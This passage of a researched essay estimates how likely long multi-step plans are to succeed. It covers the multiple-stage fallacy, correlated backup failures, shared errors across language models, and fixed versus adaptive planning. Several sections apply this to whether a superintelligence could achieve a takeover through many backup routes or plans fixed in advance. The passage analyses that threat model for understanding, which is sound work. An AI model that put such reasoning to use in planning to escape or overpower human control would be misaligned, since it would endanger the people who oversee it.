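Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure in August might have been reasonable, and 2 percent events do sometimes happen. He criticizes the 25 percent. A candidate who has won the early states is probably stronger than anyone believed in August, so the later stages should have looked easier once success in the earlier ones was assumed. Silver surely knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that people find it hard to imagine how much a surprise would change their minds. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Silver, since market prices in March also reflected everything else that had happened since August, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference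 of 50 points.

He also blames two other habits. The first is overlooking other ways to reach a stage or to do without it. Arbital gives the example of Trump, who won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place. The second is preferring moderate probabilities. The market price in March corresponded to roughly an 80 percent chance at one stage and 90 percent at the other, and a commentator who gave those figures would have sounded overconfident. Someone who gives each stage 90 percent when 97 would be right gets 73 percent instead of 91 for all three stages, and 35 percent instead of 74 for ten, so a sceptic can get a small number just by adding stages.

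The Oakland calculation has much the same faults. It has a very long list of clearances, uses the same unmeasured figure for each, does not account for agreements already won, and allows no way around a refusal.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In it, Jeff Kaufman multiplied a long series of probabilities and found revival unlikely. Yudkowsky called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his estimates were already conditional, as a footnote explained. For instance, he estimated the chance of the cryonics company going out of business assuming that society had not collapsed. He considered only revival by scanning the brain and simulating it, because he gave physical revival less than a 0.1 percent chance. He also denied looking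 for reasons to be sceptical, and said he had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

Kaufman conceded some of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen all the earlier steps succeed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of getting frozen and staying frozen, which had about a 3 percent chance of going well on Kaufman's figures. If it did go well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nearly all the later steps easier. Estimating about 30 steps properly would mean rethinking the future in this way at each one.

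Kaufman still thinks the method is good because it makes people go through the steps, and he notes that two examples can't show whether it usually helps or hurts. His best evidence is that businesses routinely estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each stage of a sale. He says these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the final number directly. But a business can count how many people go from each stage to the next, so it is multiplying measured conditional probabilities. Nobody can do this for cryonics or for takeover. Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a study of forecasting, who remembered that its best forecasters used the method all the time. This recollection is more relevant to one-off events. If it is right, careful people can use the method well, although it may still mislead everyone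 else.

The opposite error makes an outcome look nearly certain. Someone lists many routes, only one of which has to succeed, and estimates the chance of each a little too high. If the routes exclude one another, their probabilities add up, and so do the overestimates. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. The hundred plans in the forum discussion, at 3 percent each, reached 95 percent this way. If the right figure for each plan is 0.3 percent, the total is only 26 percent. Both 3 percent and 0.3 percent mean "unlikely but possible", and hardly anyone can tell them apart by thinking about a plan that nobody has tried.

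This error is harder to catch than the multiple-stage fallacy because people seldom write the sum down. They say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to estimate the total probability. Kaufman's treatment of physical revival offers a reasonable way to avoid this. He named the alternative route, gave it a separate probability, and found that it added almost nothing. Someone who says that a superintelligence would have a hundred routes to its goal could do the same for the best three or four, counting the steps in each.

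## Checking whether the backups can fail together

A plan with several unreliable routes to its goal can still be very likely to succeed. Engineers have relied on this since the 1950s, when computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes and one bad tube could spoil a calculation. They have also learned that redundancy usually fails when a single event disables all the backups at once.

### Three machines and a vote

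In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could give reliable answers if every part of it sometimes made errors. His basic idea was to give the same information to three identical machines and accept whatever answer at least two of them gave.

Suppose each machine is right with probability R, independently of the others. All three are right with probability R³, and exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding these gives the chance that the majority is right:

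3R² − 2R³

The majority is right more often than a single machine only if each machine is right more than 50 percent of the time. If each is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

How often the machines' outputs are compared by vote also matters. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) considers a computer with a 37 percent chance of finishing its working time without a fault. Building three of them and taking a vote at the end lowers the chance to 31 percent. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, tripling each one and voting after each raises it to 95 percent, provided that the voting circuits never fail. Voting helps a great deal in this design because each module is about 98 percent reliable.

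All these figures assume that errors are independent. Without that assumption, von Neumann could guarantee only that the chance of a wrong result was no more than the sum of the chances of error in the three inputs and the voting part, so the chance of error might grow at every stage. He therefore wanted to shuffle the wires between stages so that errors with a common origin would not enter the same vote again. He also admitted that his assumption of a constant error rate for every part was unrealistic.

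Redundant machines have to vote because nobody can tell which of them is right. A traveller with three routes to the airport, however, needs only one to work, and she will know when it has. If each route works 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one works 78 percent of the time. Poor backups can therefore be well worth having when success is easy to recognise, but a majority vote among three poor opinions about what to do may be worse than relying on one.

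### What one shared cause does

A *shared cause of failure* is one fault that disables several backups at once. Suppose that a plan has n backups, and that with probability c something happens that disables all of them. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability f. The chance that they all fail is then

c + (1 − c)fⁿ

The table uses f = 0.3, so each backup works 70 percent of the time if the shared cause does not occur.

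| Number of backups | All fail if c = 0 | All fail if c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

With five backups, a 5 percent chance of a shared cause of failure makes total failure more than 20 times as likely as it would be without one. Adding five more backups barely lowers the chance of total failure, and no number of backups can bring it below 5 percent. With the original five, halving c lowers it to 2.7 percent.

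The first row shows why people miss shared causes. Someone who tests one backup at a time will find that it fails 33.5 percent of the time instead of 30, and could easily blame the difference on bad luck. The gap becomes large only when several backups have to work together, and by then the planner may already be relying on them.

In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that the industry thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Nobody had considered volcanic ash, which clogged all four engines. They restarted after the aircraft sank out of the ash cloud.

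Besides their surroundings, backups can share a design or a maintenance crew, and either can make them fail together. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. Its backup was identical, so it shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had left the seals off the oil lines of all three.

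An extra backup can also add a new danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the aircraft is lost on 2.8 percent of flights. With four, it almost never loses all its engines, but there are more engines that could explode, so it is lost on 3.9 percent of flights.

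### More guards, less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work, and an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of these three effects.

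The value of adding backups depends heavily on the size of these effects. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current value. The force then becomes almost 100 percent effective and stays that way as it grows. Nobody had published data that could show which assumption was closer to the truth.

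Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards is a serious problem if three attackers arrive, but one among twenty probably isn't. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task. Sagan's argument is therefore a warning to check how backups affect one another, and he did not present it as proof that extra guards do harm. Bunn suggested looking at the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already held to find out what happens as guard forces grow.

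### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers who worry that identical backups will fail together can have different people design them. In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so that a vote among them would be very reliable. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

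Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

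Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The shared faults were not confined to one university, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

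Knight and Leveson offer two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Or testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones behind. If the second explanation is right, planners can't rely on careful review to make backups independent. Review would improve every backup, but a larger share of the remaining faults would appear in more than one.

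Knight and Leveson reject calculating the combined reliability of several programs as if they failed independently. Their experiment doesn't show that using several programs is pointless. They say that their result might not extend to other applications, and that a larger number of versions might still achieve the required reliability.

### Language models also share errors

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. An AI could also ask several other models to check its plans. These checks would help less than the number of models suggests if the models tend to make the same errors.

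In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

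Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of this may come from the questions rather than the models. Good models mostly miss questions with a very tempting wrong answer, and when the official answer is mistaken, they will agree on an answer that counts as wrong. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that models' errors will become more independent as the models improve.

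Shared mistakes can make voting much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the most common answer was often wrong.

Forecasts are closer to what a planner needs, because nobody can look up the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A planner who consulted all three models would learn only slightly more than one who consulted a single model.

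### A million moves without an error

Redundancy has also worked strikingly well with language models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a tower of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error in every thousand moves has practically no chance of getting them all right.

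Meyerson and colleagues divided the task as finely as they could, with a separate set of calls to the model for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next step. The program threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from confused reasoning.

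For each move, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. If p is 0.999, a lead of one vote leaves an error rate of one in a thousand. A lead of two votes lowers it to about one in a million, which gives a 35 percent chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. With a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion and the chance of a perfect solution is 99.9 percent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes per move.

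The system solved the puzzle without a single error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, so its reliability came from dividing the task and voting rather than from exceptional intelligence. This supports the view that a long plan can succeed even if its individual steps are unreliable.

The errors were independent enough for the method to work, but not completely independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were much harder than others, and one needed 18 votes. The paper prints two wrong answers for that move, and in both the model had read a stack of disks from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question in such cases, since asking again in the same words may produce the same error.

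The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each move had exactly one correct answer, which made votes easy to count, and each prompt contained everything needed to find it. The disks stayed where they were while the program collected votes, and a wrong vote cost only a little money. Most importantly, the prompt gave the model the solution, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can execute a strategy, not whether they can find one.

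In a smaller experiment on the harder problem, the models also voted on how to break a multiplication into parts, and the system multiplied six-digit numbers correctly about 95 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but a planner can check multiplication much more easily than a plan for something new.

Voting can't correct a mistake in the prompt, because every voter receives the same instruction. The strategy in the prompt is right only for an even number of disks. If the puzzle had 21 disks, a system that followed the strategy perfectly would make more than two million legal moves and build the tower on the wrong peg, and the votes might be almost unanimous at every move.

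### Backups from one planner

A superintelligence's backup plans could have the same weakness, because they would all be based on one planner's beliefs, including any false ones. If the traveller has written down the wrong date for her meeting, she can arrange a train, a coach and a taxi, and each will get her to the airport on the wrong day.

In the formula, the probability of such a mistake is part of c, which extra backups can't reduce. So anyone defending the plan must argue that the planner is very unlikely to be wrong about an assumption that all the backups share.

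Defenders can reply that a good planner would know this too, and would choose routes that depend on different assumptions. This reply is strong because engineers already do this with some success. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a problem that affects one instrument may leave the others working. Knight and Leveson recommend something similar for software. They want researchers to study the faults that separate teams share and look for ways to design them out, rather than hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Downer reports that backups with different designs do better in experiments than identical ones, although not as well as independent ones would.

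A superintelligence would probably be better than any engineer at finding hidden connections between its backups, and it should start with fewer false beliefs. Better planning can therefore reduce c as well as f, and critics who treat a planner's blind spots as fixed overstate the problem's difficulty.

But a planner can deliberately vary only the assumptions it knows it is making. The designers who gave the 747 four engines could plan for many kinds of engine trouble, but volcanic ash was not among them. Variety sometimes protects against an unknown danger by luck. For example, an instrument that uses radar may keep working when something unexpectedly affects air pressure. The planner can't know how much of this protection it has.

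Some assumptions are also very hard to vary. All the backups have the same goal, and they usually operate in the same surroundings. Downer gives the example of a 20-pound swan, which will strain any engine built to survive birds of less than 4 pounds, however much the engines differ otherwise. If the same AI carries out all the plans, a weakness in how it acts may affect them all. An opponent can also be a shared cause of failure, if noticing one attempt leads them to guard against the rest.

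Backups that differ more from each other may also be individually more likely to fail. Suppose the planner replaces five similar backups, which each fail 30 percent of the time, with five very different ones that each fail half the time. If this cuts c from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of total failure falls only from 5.2 to 4.1 percent. If c falls only to 3 percent, the chance of total failure rises to 6 percent, and the original backups would have been better.

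Finally, the planner will find it hard to check whether its backups are independent. Two independent backups that each fail once in 10,000 uses should fail together once in 100 million, so confirming this by experiment would take hundreds of millions of trials. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable. Takeover arguments don't usually need such reliability, but they concern plans that nobody has tried. The planner would have to judge its backups' independence using the same beliefs about the world that it used to design them.

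Anyone assessing a claim about many backups can at least group them by what they assume. Suppose a hundred plans fall into four groups, each relying on a different belief, and every plan in a group fails if its belief is false. If each belief has an independent 50 percent chance of being true, the hundred plans together have at most a 94 percent chance of success. If all four groups also rely on a fifth, independent belief that has an 80 percent chance of being true, the limit falls to 75 percent, and adding another hundred plans of the same four types would not raise it.

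## What can be decided in advance, and what that costs

A planner who can't observe anything may still be certain of reaching her goal if her actions lead from different situations to the same outcome. Mathematicians have worked out when this is possible and how much a planner loses by fixing her actions in advance. The loss ranges from nothing to almost everything, depending on the consequences of a failed step and how many resources can run out.

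### Reaching a goal without looking

Conformant planning looks for a fixed plan that works in every foreseen case. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) gives a simple test for such a plan, which is that it must work as an ordinary plan for each possible starting state separately.

Suppose a dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and the planner can't see it. She wants it to end at 0 and has two actions. Action a moves the dial on by one position, and from 3 back to 0. Action b moves it from 3 to 0 and does nothing in any other position. The sequence b aaa b aaa b brings the dial to 0 wherever it starts:

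| Actions so far | Positions still possible |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2 |
| b aaa | 0, 1, 3 |
| b aaa b | 0, 1 |
| b aaa b aaa | 0, 3 |
| b aaa b aaa b | 0 |

Each b merges position 3 with position 0, and the three a's in between turn the dial so that the next b has two positions to merge.

Someone who could see the dial would need at most three actions, and 1.5 on average if all four positions were equally likely. Without looking, the shortest sequence that works has nine actions. The dial belongs to a family of systems that the mathematician Jan Černý described. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (Volkov, 2025) shows that the member with n states needs (n − 1)² actions without looking. A dial with 100 positions therefore takes 9,801 actions, compared with at most 99 for someone who can look.

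Since the 1960s, mathematicians have tried to prove that no system with n states needs more than (n − 1)² actions, provided that some sequence works at all. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) still lists this as an open problem. The proven limit stood for decades at (n³ − n)/6, or 166,650 actions for 100 states, and newer proofs have lowered it only slightly. Most systems have much shorter sequences, though. Szykuła reports that a large random system with two available actions almost always has a working sequence whose length grows little faster than the square root of the number of states.

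Some systems have no such sequence. To end in a single state, the planner needs actions that merge states, and some actions only swap them. The security robot that has to lock a window has this problem, because two possibilities remain however often it flips the lock. According to Szykuła, such a sequence exists exactly when, for every pair of states, some sequence of actions brings both to the same state.

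### Walls and grippers instead of sensors

Physical obstacles often reduce the number of states a robot could be in. *Unitary Realizations of Synchronizing Automata in Quantum Systems* (2026) gives the example of a robot on a 3×3 grid that can only step forward or turn left. If it faces the edge of the grid, a step leaves it where it is. The robot starts in an unknown cell, facing an unknown direction, so there are 36 possibilities. It takes two steps, turns, takes two more, turns, takes one, turns, and takes one last step. The first two steps bring it to an edge and the next two into a corner. The last two move it one cell away from each edge, into the centre.

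Factories use the same idea to line up parts that arrive in unknown orientations, usually by sending them along a conveyor belt past fixed obstacles. *Between primitive and 2-transitive* (2015) recommends doing this before the parts reach a robot because it is "much cheaper and less error-prone".

The roboticist Ken Goldberg proved in 1993 that a gripper with two flat, parallel jaws and no sensors can orient any part with a polygonal outline through a suitable series of squeezes. Without friction, a part turns as the jaws close until one of its sides lies flat against a jaw. A brick that is twice as long as it is wide may start at any angle, but after one squeeze the jaws are pressing on either its long sides or its short sides. If the gripper then opens, turns by 45 degrees and squeezes again, the jaws end up on the long sides either way. The only remaining uncertainty about the brick's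 orientation is whether it is rotated by half a turn, which makes no difference to how the jaws grip it.

Slack can also work this way. If a traveller waits for the 8:50 train, she takes the same train whether she reaches the station at 8:10, 8:45 or any time between. Waiting merges many possible arrival times into one situation, so the rest of her plan doesn't depend on how late her bus to the station was.

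These planners can work without knowing the state, but they must know how the system behaves. If the robot's grid were five cells wide, two steps would not always reach an edge, and the same instructions would leave the robot in different cells depending on where it began. An obstacle may also have effects the planner did not intend. *Traversing automata with current state uncertainty under LTLf constraints* (2023) describes a part with a lid that an obstacle can open, so the line needs another obstacle, such as a low bar, to close it. Palacios and Geffner write that "few practical problems are purely conformant", and see such plans mainly as useful pieces of plans that also include observations.

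### Sending a message without hearing back

In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of the mathematical theory of communication, proved a theorem suggesting that random failures during the work do not make observation more necessary than an unknown start does.

Suppose a sender transmits packets of data, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. If the receiver reports every loss, the sender can repeat lost packets until they arrive, delivering an average of 9 packets for every 10 transmissions. Shannon had already shown that a sender who hears nothing back can get arbitrarily close to this rate with an arbitrarily small chance of error. The 1956 theorem shows that reports from the receiver can't raise the limit.

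A sender who gets no feedback needs a good code. If she sent every packet of a 1,000-packet message three times, she would use 3,000 transmissions and would probably still lose one packet completely. An ideal code combines the packets mathematically so that any 1,000 transmissions that arrive are enough to reconstruct the message. With it, she needs only about 1,150 transmissions to keep the chance of failure below 0.1 percent. Both methods are fixed plans, and the second is far better only because someone thought harder beforehand. This is the best formal support for the idea that clever planning can replace observation.

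But the theorem has four conditions. The channel must be *memoryless*, which means that the chance of losing a packet doesn't depend on what happened to earlier ones. The sender must also know that chance. If it is really 20 percent, her 1,150 transmissions deliver about 920 packets and the message almost certainly fails, whereas a sender who hears about losses keeps transmitting. The message must be long, because the share of packets lost is more predictable over many packets. A message of 10 packets needs 15 transmissions to bring the chance of failure down to 0.2 percent, which is 50 percent extra instead of 15 percent. Finally, the sender must accept some chance of error. Shannon showed in the same paper that feedback can raise the rate on some channels if no errors are allowed.

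In this example, the sender's actions are fixed, but the receiver detects which packets have arrived and uses them to calculate the missing ones. Few plans have anyone in that role. If a traveller misses her train, nobody at the airport can use the completed parts of her journey to replace the missed one.

### Finding a fixed plan

Even if a fixed plan exists, the planner has to find it, which is easy when the planner can list all the states. Szykuła describes a method for checking whether a system like the dial has a suitable sequence, in time that grows only with the square of the number of states. But planners usually describe the world by facts that may be true or false, and 30 such facts give more than a billion states. A planner who can't observe anything also has to keep track of which states are still possible. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of possible sets of those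 states has 309 digits.

*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) compares planning problems by how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether any plan is certain to work. The table lists the problems from easiest to hardest.

| What the planner knows or can observe | Kind of plan | What the worst cases require |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the start and the effect of every action | Fixed | Memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem |
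| Can observe everything during the work | Contingent | Time that grows exponentially |
| Can observe nothing | Fixed | Memory that grows exponentially |
| Can observe some things | Contingent | Time that grows as an exponential of an exponential |

A planner who will observe nothing during execution has a harder problem to solve beforehand than one who will see everything. Contingent plans are hardest to find when the planner will see only part of the situation, because she has to track sets of possible states and also prepare for different observations.

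Palacios and Geffner explain why many problems are easier than the worst case. Suppose a planner wants 20 lamps to be off and doesn't know which are on. There are more than a million possible starting states, but if each lamp has its own off-switch, she can check her plan one lamp at a time. Palacios and Geffner measure how much a problem's unknown facts interact, and call this its "width". If the width is small, a plan that works from a fairly short list of critical starting states works from every possible starting state. Most of the standard test problems had a small width.

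The problem is harder if the planner needs a fixed plan that works with a probability of, say, at least 90 percent. Rintanen reports that whether such a plan exists is undecidable, so no algorithm, even one run by a superintelligence, can answer correctly in every case. A longer plan might always do slightly better, so there is no general length at which the search can stop. The obstacle is smaller than it sounds because the question becomes decidable once the planner limits the plan's length, and a planner only has to solve the problem it actually faces.

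### The adaptivity gap

So far the goal has been all or nothing, but in many problems a fixed plan achieves something, though less than a plan that adjusts to what the planner observes along the way. The *adaptivity gap* measures this difference as the expected value of the best adaptive policy divided by that of the best policy fixed in advance. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) introduced it for the problem of packing a knapsack with items of uncertain size. The planner knows each item's value and the probability of each size, but learns the actual size only when she puts the item in. The first item that doesn't fit adds no value and ends the packing. The knapsack can also represent the time before a deadline, and the items can represent jobs of uncertain length.

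Suppose the knapsack has a capacity of 1 and we have three items. A is worth 10, and its size is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. B is worth 6 and has a size of 0.8. C is worth 3 and has a size of 0.4.

| Policy | Earned if A is 0.2 | Earned if A is 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| A, then C, then B | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| B, then A, then C | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| A, then B if A is 0.2, or C if A is 0.6 | 16 | 13 | 14.5 |

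No other fixed order earns more than 13. The adaptivity gap is 14.5 ÷ 13, or about 1.12, so the planner who can't look earns about 10 percent less than one who can.

The gap depends on how uncertain the planner is about A's size. If A is small with probability p, the planner who looks earns 13 + 3p on average, while the best fixed order earns the larger of 13 and 10 + 6p. The gap is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half, where the planner is most uncertain about what she will see.

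The adaptive policy in the last row is still a contingent plan, since the planner knows every size A might have. The adaptivity gap therefore measures how much observation helps a planner who has foreseen every possibility, and excludes anything she might gain by responding to a surprise.

Dean and colleagues give another example, with a gap close to 5/4, that shows one way a fixed order does harm. The first item is worth 1 and is equally likely to take up no room or the whole knapsack. The second is worth 1 and always takes up the whole knapsack. The third is worth 100 but has a 99 percent chance of not fitting at all, and otherwise takes up no room. Since trying the third item nearly always ends the packing, the planner should try it only when she has nothing else to gain, which is after the first item if that filled the knapsack and after the second if it didn't. A planner who checks how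 much room the first item took before choosing the next earns 2.5 on average, while the best fixed order earns only 2.005.

### How large the gap can get

Dean and colleagues proved that the adaptivity gap of this knapsack problem is at most 4. Some fixed order of items earns at least a quarter of what the best adaptive policy earns, regardless of the number of items or the odds of their sizes, and an efficient algorithm can find such an order. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the largest gap shown to occur from 1.25 to about 1.37.

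This is a strong result for fixed plans because it covers problems in which the adaptive policy is far too complicated to write out. But a quarter of the value may be too little for a planner with only one goal. If a similar bound applied to the chance of reaching that goal, a planner who would succeed 90 percent of the time by observing results and adapting would be guaranteed only a 22.5 percent chance with a fixed plan.

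Barak and Talgam-Cohen mainly study a harsher rule, under which an overflow forfeits everything in the knapsack. They compare this to a drone that loses all the samples it has collected if its battery runs out. Suppose there are two samples worth 10 each. The first uses 10 or 90 percent of the battery with equal chance, and the second always uses 90 percent. A drone told to collect both brings home 20 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 10, the same as if it collected only one. A drone that checks its battery after the first sample can go home when the charge is low, and averages 15. Under the milder rule, a fixed order would average 15 without checking, because trying for the second sample would not risk the first.

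The gap of 1.5 in this example is the largest possible with two items. Barak and Talgam-Cohen proved that with more items the gap can be as large as 2 and never exceeds about 8.47.

There is a limit because, however cleverly a planner reacts, the items she tries have an average total size of at most 2. Everything before the last item fits into the knapsack, and an oversized last item counts as 1. She therefore can't earn more than someone who fills a knapsack of size 2 with the items that offer the most value for their average size. That is at most 2V, where V is the value of filling a knapsack of size 1 in the same way. A planner who can't look takes items from the top of the same ranking until their average total size is 0.5. These items are worth at least V/2 and have at least a 50 percent chance of fitting, so she earns at least V/4, which is an eighth of 2V. The limit rises from 8 to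 8.47 because the items' average sizes may not add up to exactly 0.5. In effect, this planner makes up for being unable to look by leaving half of the knapsack empty on average.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen also asked how much a few looks at the knapsack would recover. A single look can raise the planner's earnings by a factor of up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. In the drone's case, the factor is 1.5. For knapsacks with many small items, they describe a policy that packs a batch, looks at the room left, and uses that to choose the size of the next batch. With no looks, the policy is guaranteed to come within a factor of about 8 of the best adaptive policy. The factor falls to about 6.75 with one look, 6.3 with two, and 5.4 with a very large number, so the first look provides nearly half of the improvement. For items of all sizes, a limited number of looks brings the factor down to about 6.44. These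 guarantees are for the worst case, and the actual losses may be much smaller.

A knapsack has only one limit, but most projects can run out of several things. *Adaptivity and Approximation for Stochastic Packing Problems*, also by Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, shows that the gap can be much larger when there are several limits. Suppose there are 100 types of job, each with its own budget. Each job has a 10 percent chance of using up the whole budget for its type, and if a job needs a budget that is already gone, all work stops. Someone who watches the budgets does jobs of each type until its budget is gone, and finishes 1,000 jobs on average. Someone following a fixed list has to guess in advance how long each budget will last, and can't average more than 200. With d separate budgets, the gap can be a factor of √d/2 or more, so it has no fixed upper limit.

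### When each attempt costs something

In the knapsack problem, trying a job is free. In *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies*, Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2026) study a planner who has to pay for each job before she knows how long it will take. With this payment, the gap between the best fixed plan and the best adaptive plan can be arbitrarily large, even when time is the only limited resource.

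Suppose each job costs 99 and pays 100 if it is finished by the deadline, so a success earns 1 and a failure loses 99. Each job has a 98 percent chance of taking almost no time and a 2 percent chance of taking all the time that is left, though it still finishes just before the deadline. Someone who watches the clock can take one job after another and stop when the time is gone. If there are enough jobs, she finishes 50 on average, earning 1 on each, and never loses anything. The best fixed plan is to do one job and earn 1. Adding a second job would gain 0.98 on average from the cases in which it succeeded, but lose 1.98 on average from the 2 percent of cases in which the first job left no time for it.

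Barak and colleagues proved that the gap for fixed plans grows in proportion to the cost of a job divided by the net gain from a success, a ratio that is 99 in this example. The gap is therefore small when the net gain is large relative to the cost, and it grows without limit as the net gain approaches zero.

A little observation solves most of the problem. In the example, the planner can fix the order of the jobs in advance and needs only a rule for when to stop. In other cases this isn't enough, and the gap can still grow with the square root of the same ratio. But if she also gives each job a threshold, and skips the job when less time than that remains, the gap never exceeds a constant, however little the jobs pay. She can work out the order and all the thresholds before she starts, and then only has to compare the time left with each job's threshold. This supports the view that nearly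 all the intelligence can go into the planning, although the plan still fails if nobody reads the clock.

### What the theorems assume

In all these comparisons, both planners start with the same probabilities, and only one observes what happens during execution. Better forecasts can help far more than observation. Dean and colleagues illustrate this with a knapsack example, which can be restated in terms of jobs. A planner has 20 jobs worth 1 each, and each is equally likely to take no time or more time than she has. She does jobs until one overruns, so she finishes about one on average, and watching the clock doesn't help her. If she knew beforehand which jobs were quick, she would finish 10 on average. A superintelligence that could find out such facts in advance might do much better with a fixed plan than the best human planner could by watching.

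The same example works only if the planner can't abandon a job she has started. If she could, she would drop any job that didn't finish at once and start the next, and she would also finish 10 on average without knowing anything in advance. The limit of 4 on the gap doesn't apply when a planner can notice that a step is failing and stop it.

The theorems also require the planner to know the odds. Suppose the planner with items A, B and C believes A has a 90 percent chance of being small. She chooses the order A, B, C and expects to earn 15.4. If the chance is really 10 percent, she earns 10.6 on average. Someone who looks at the size of A before choosing between B and C earns 13.3 and doesn't need to know the odds. Dean and colleagues also assume that the sizes are independent. If they were related, the size of one item would be evidence about the others, and looking could be worth more.

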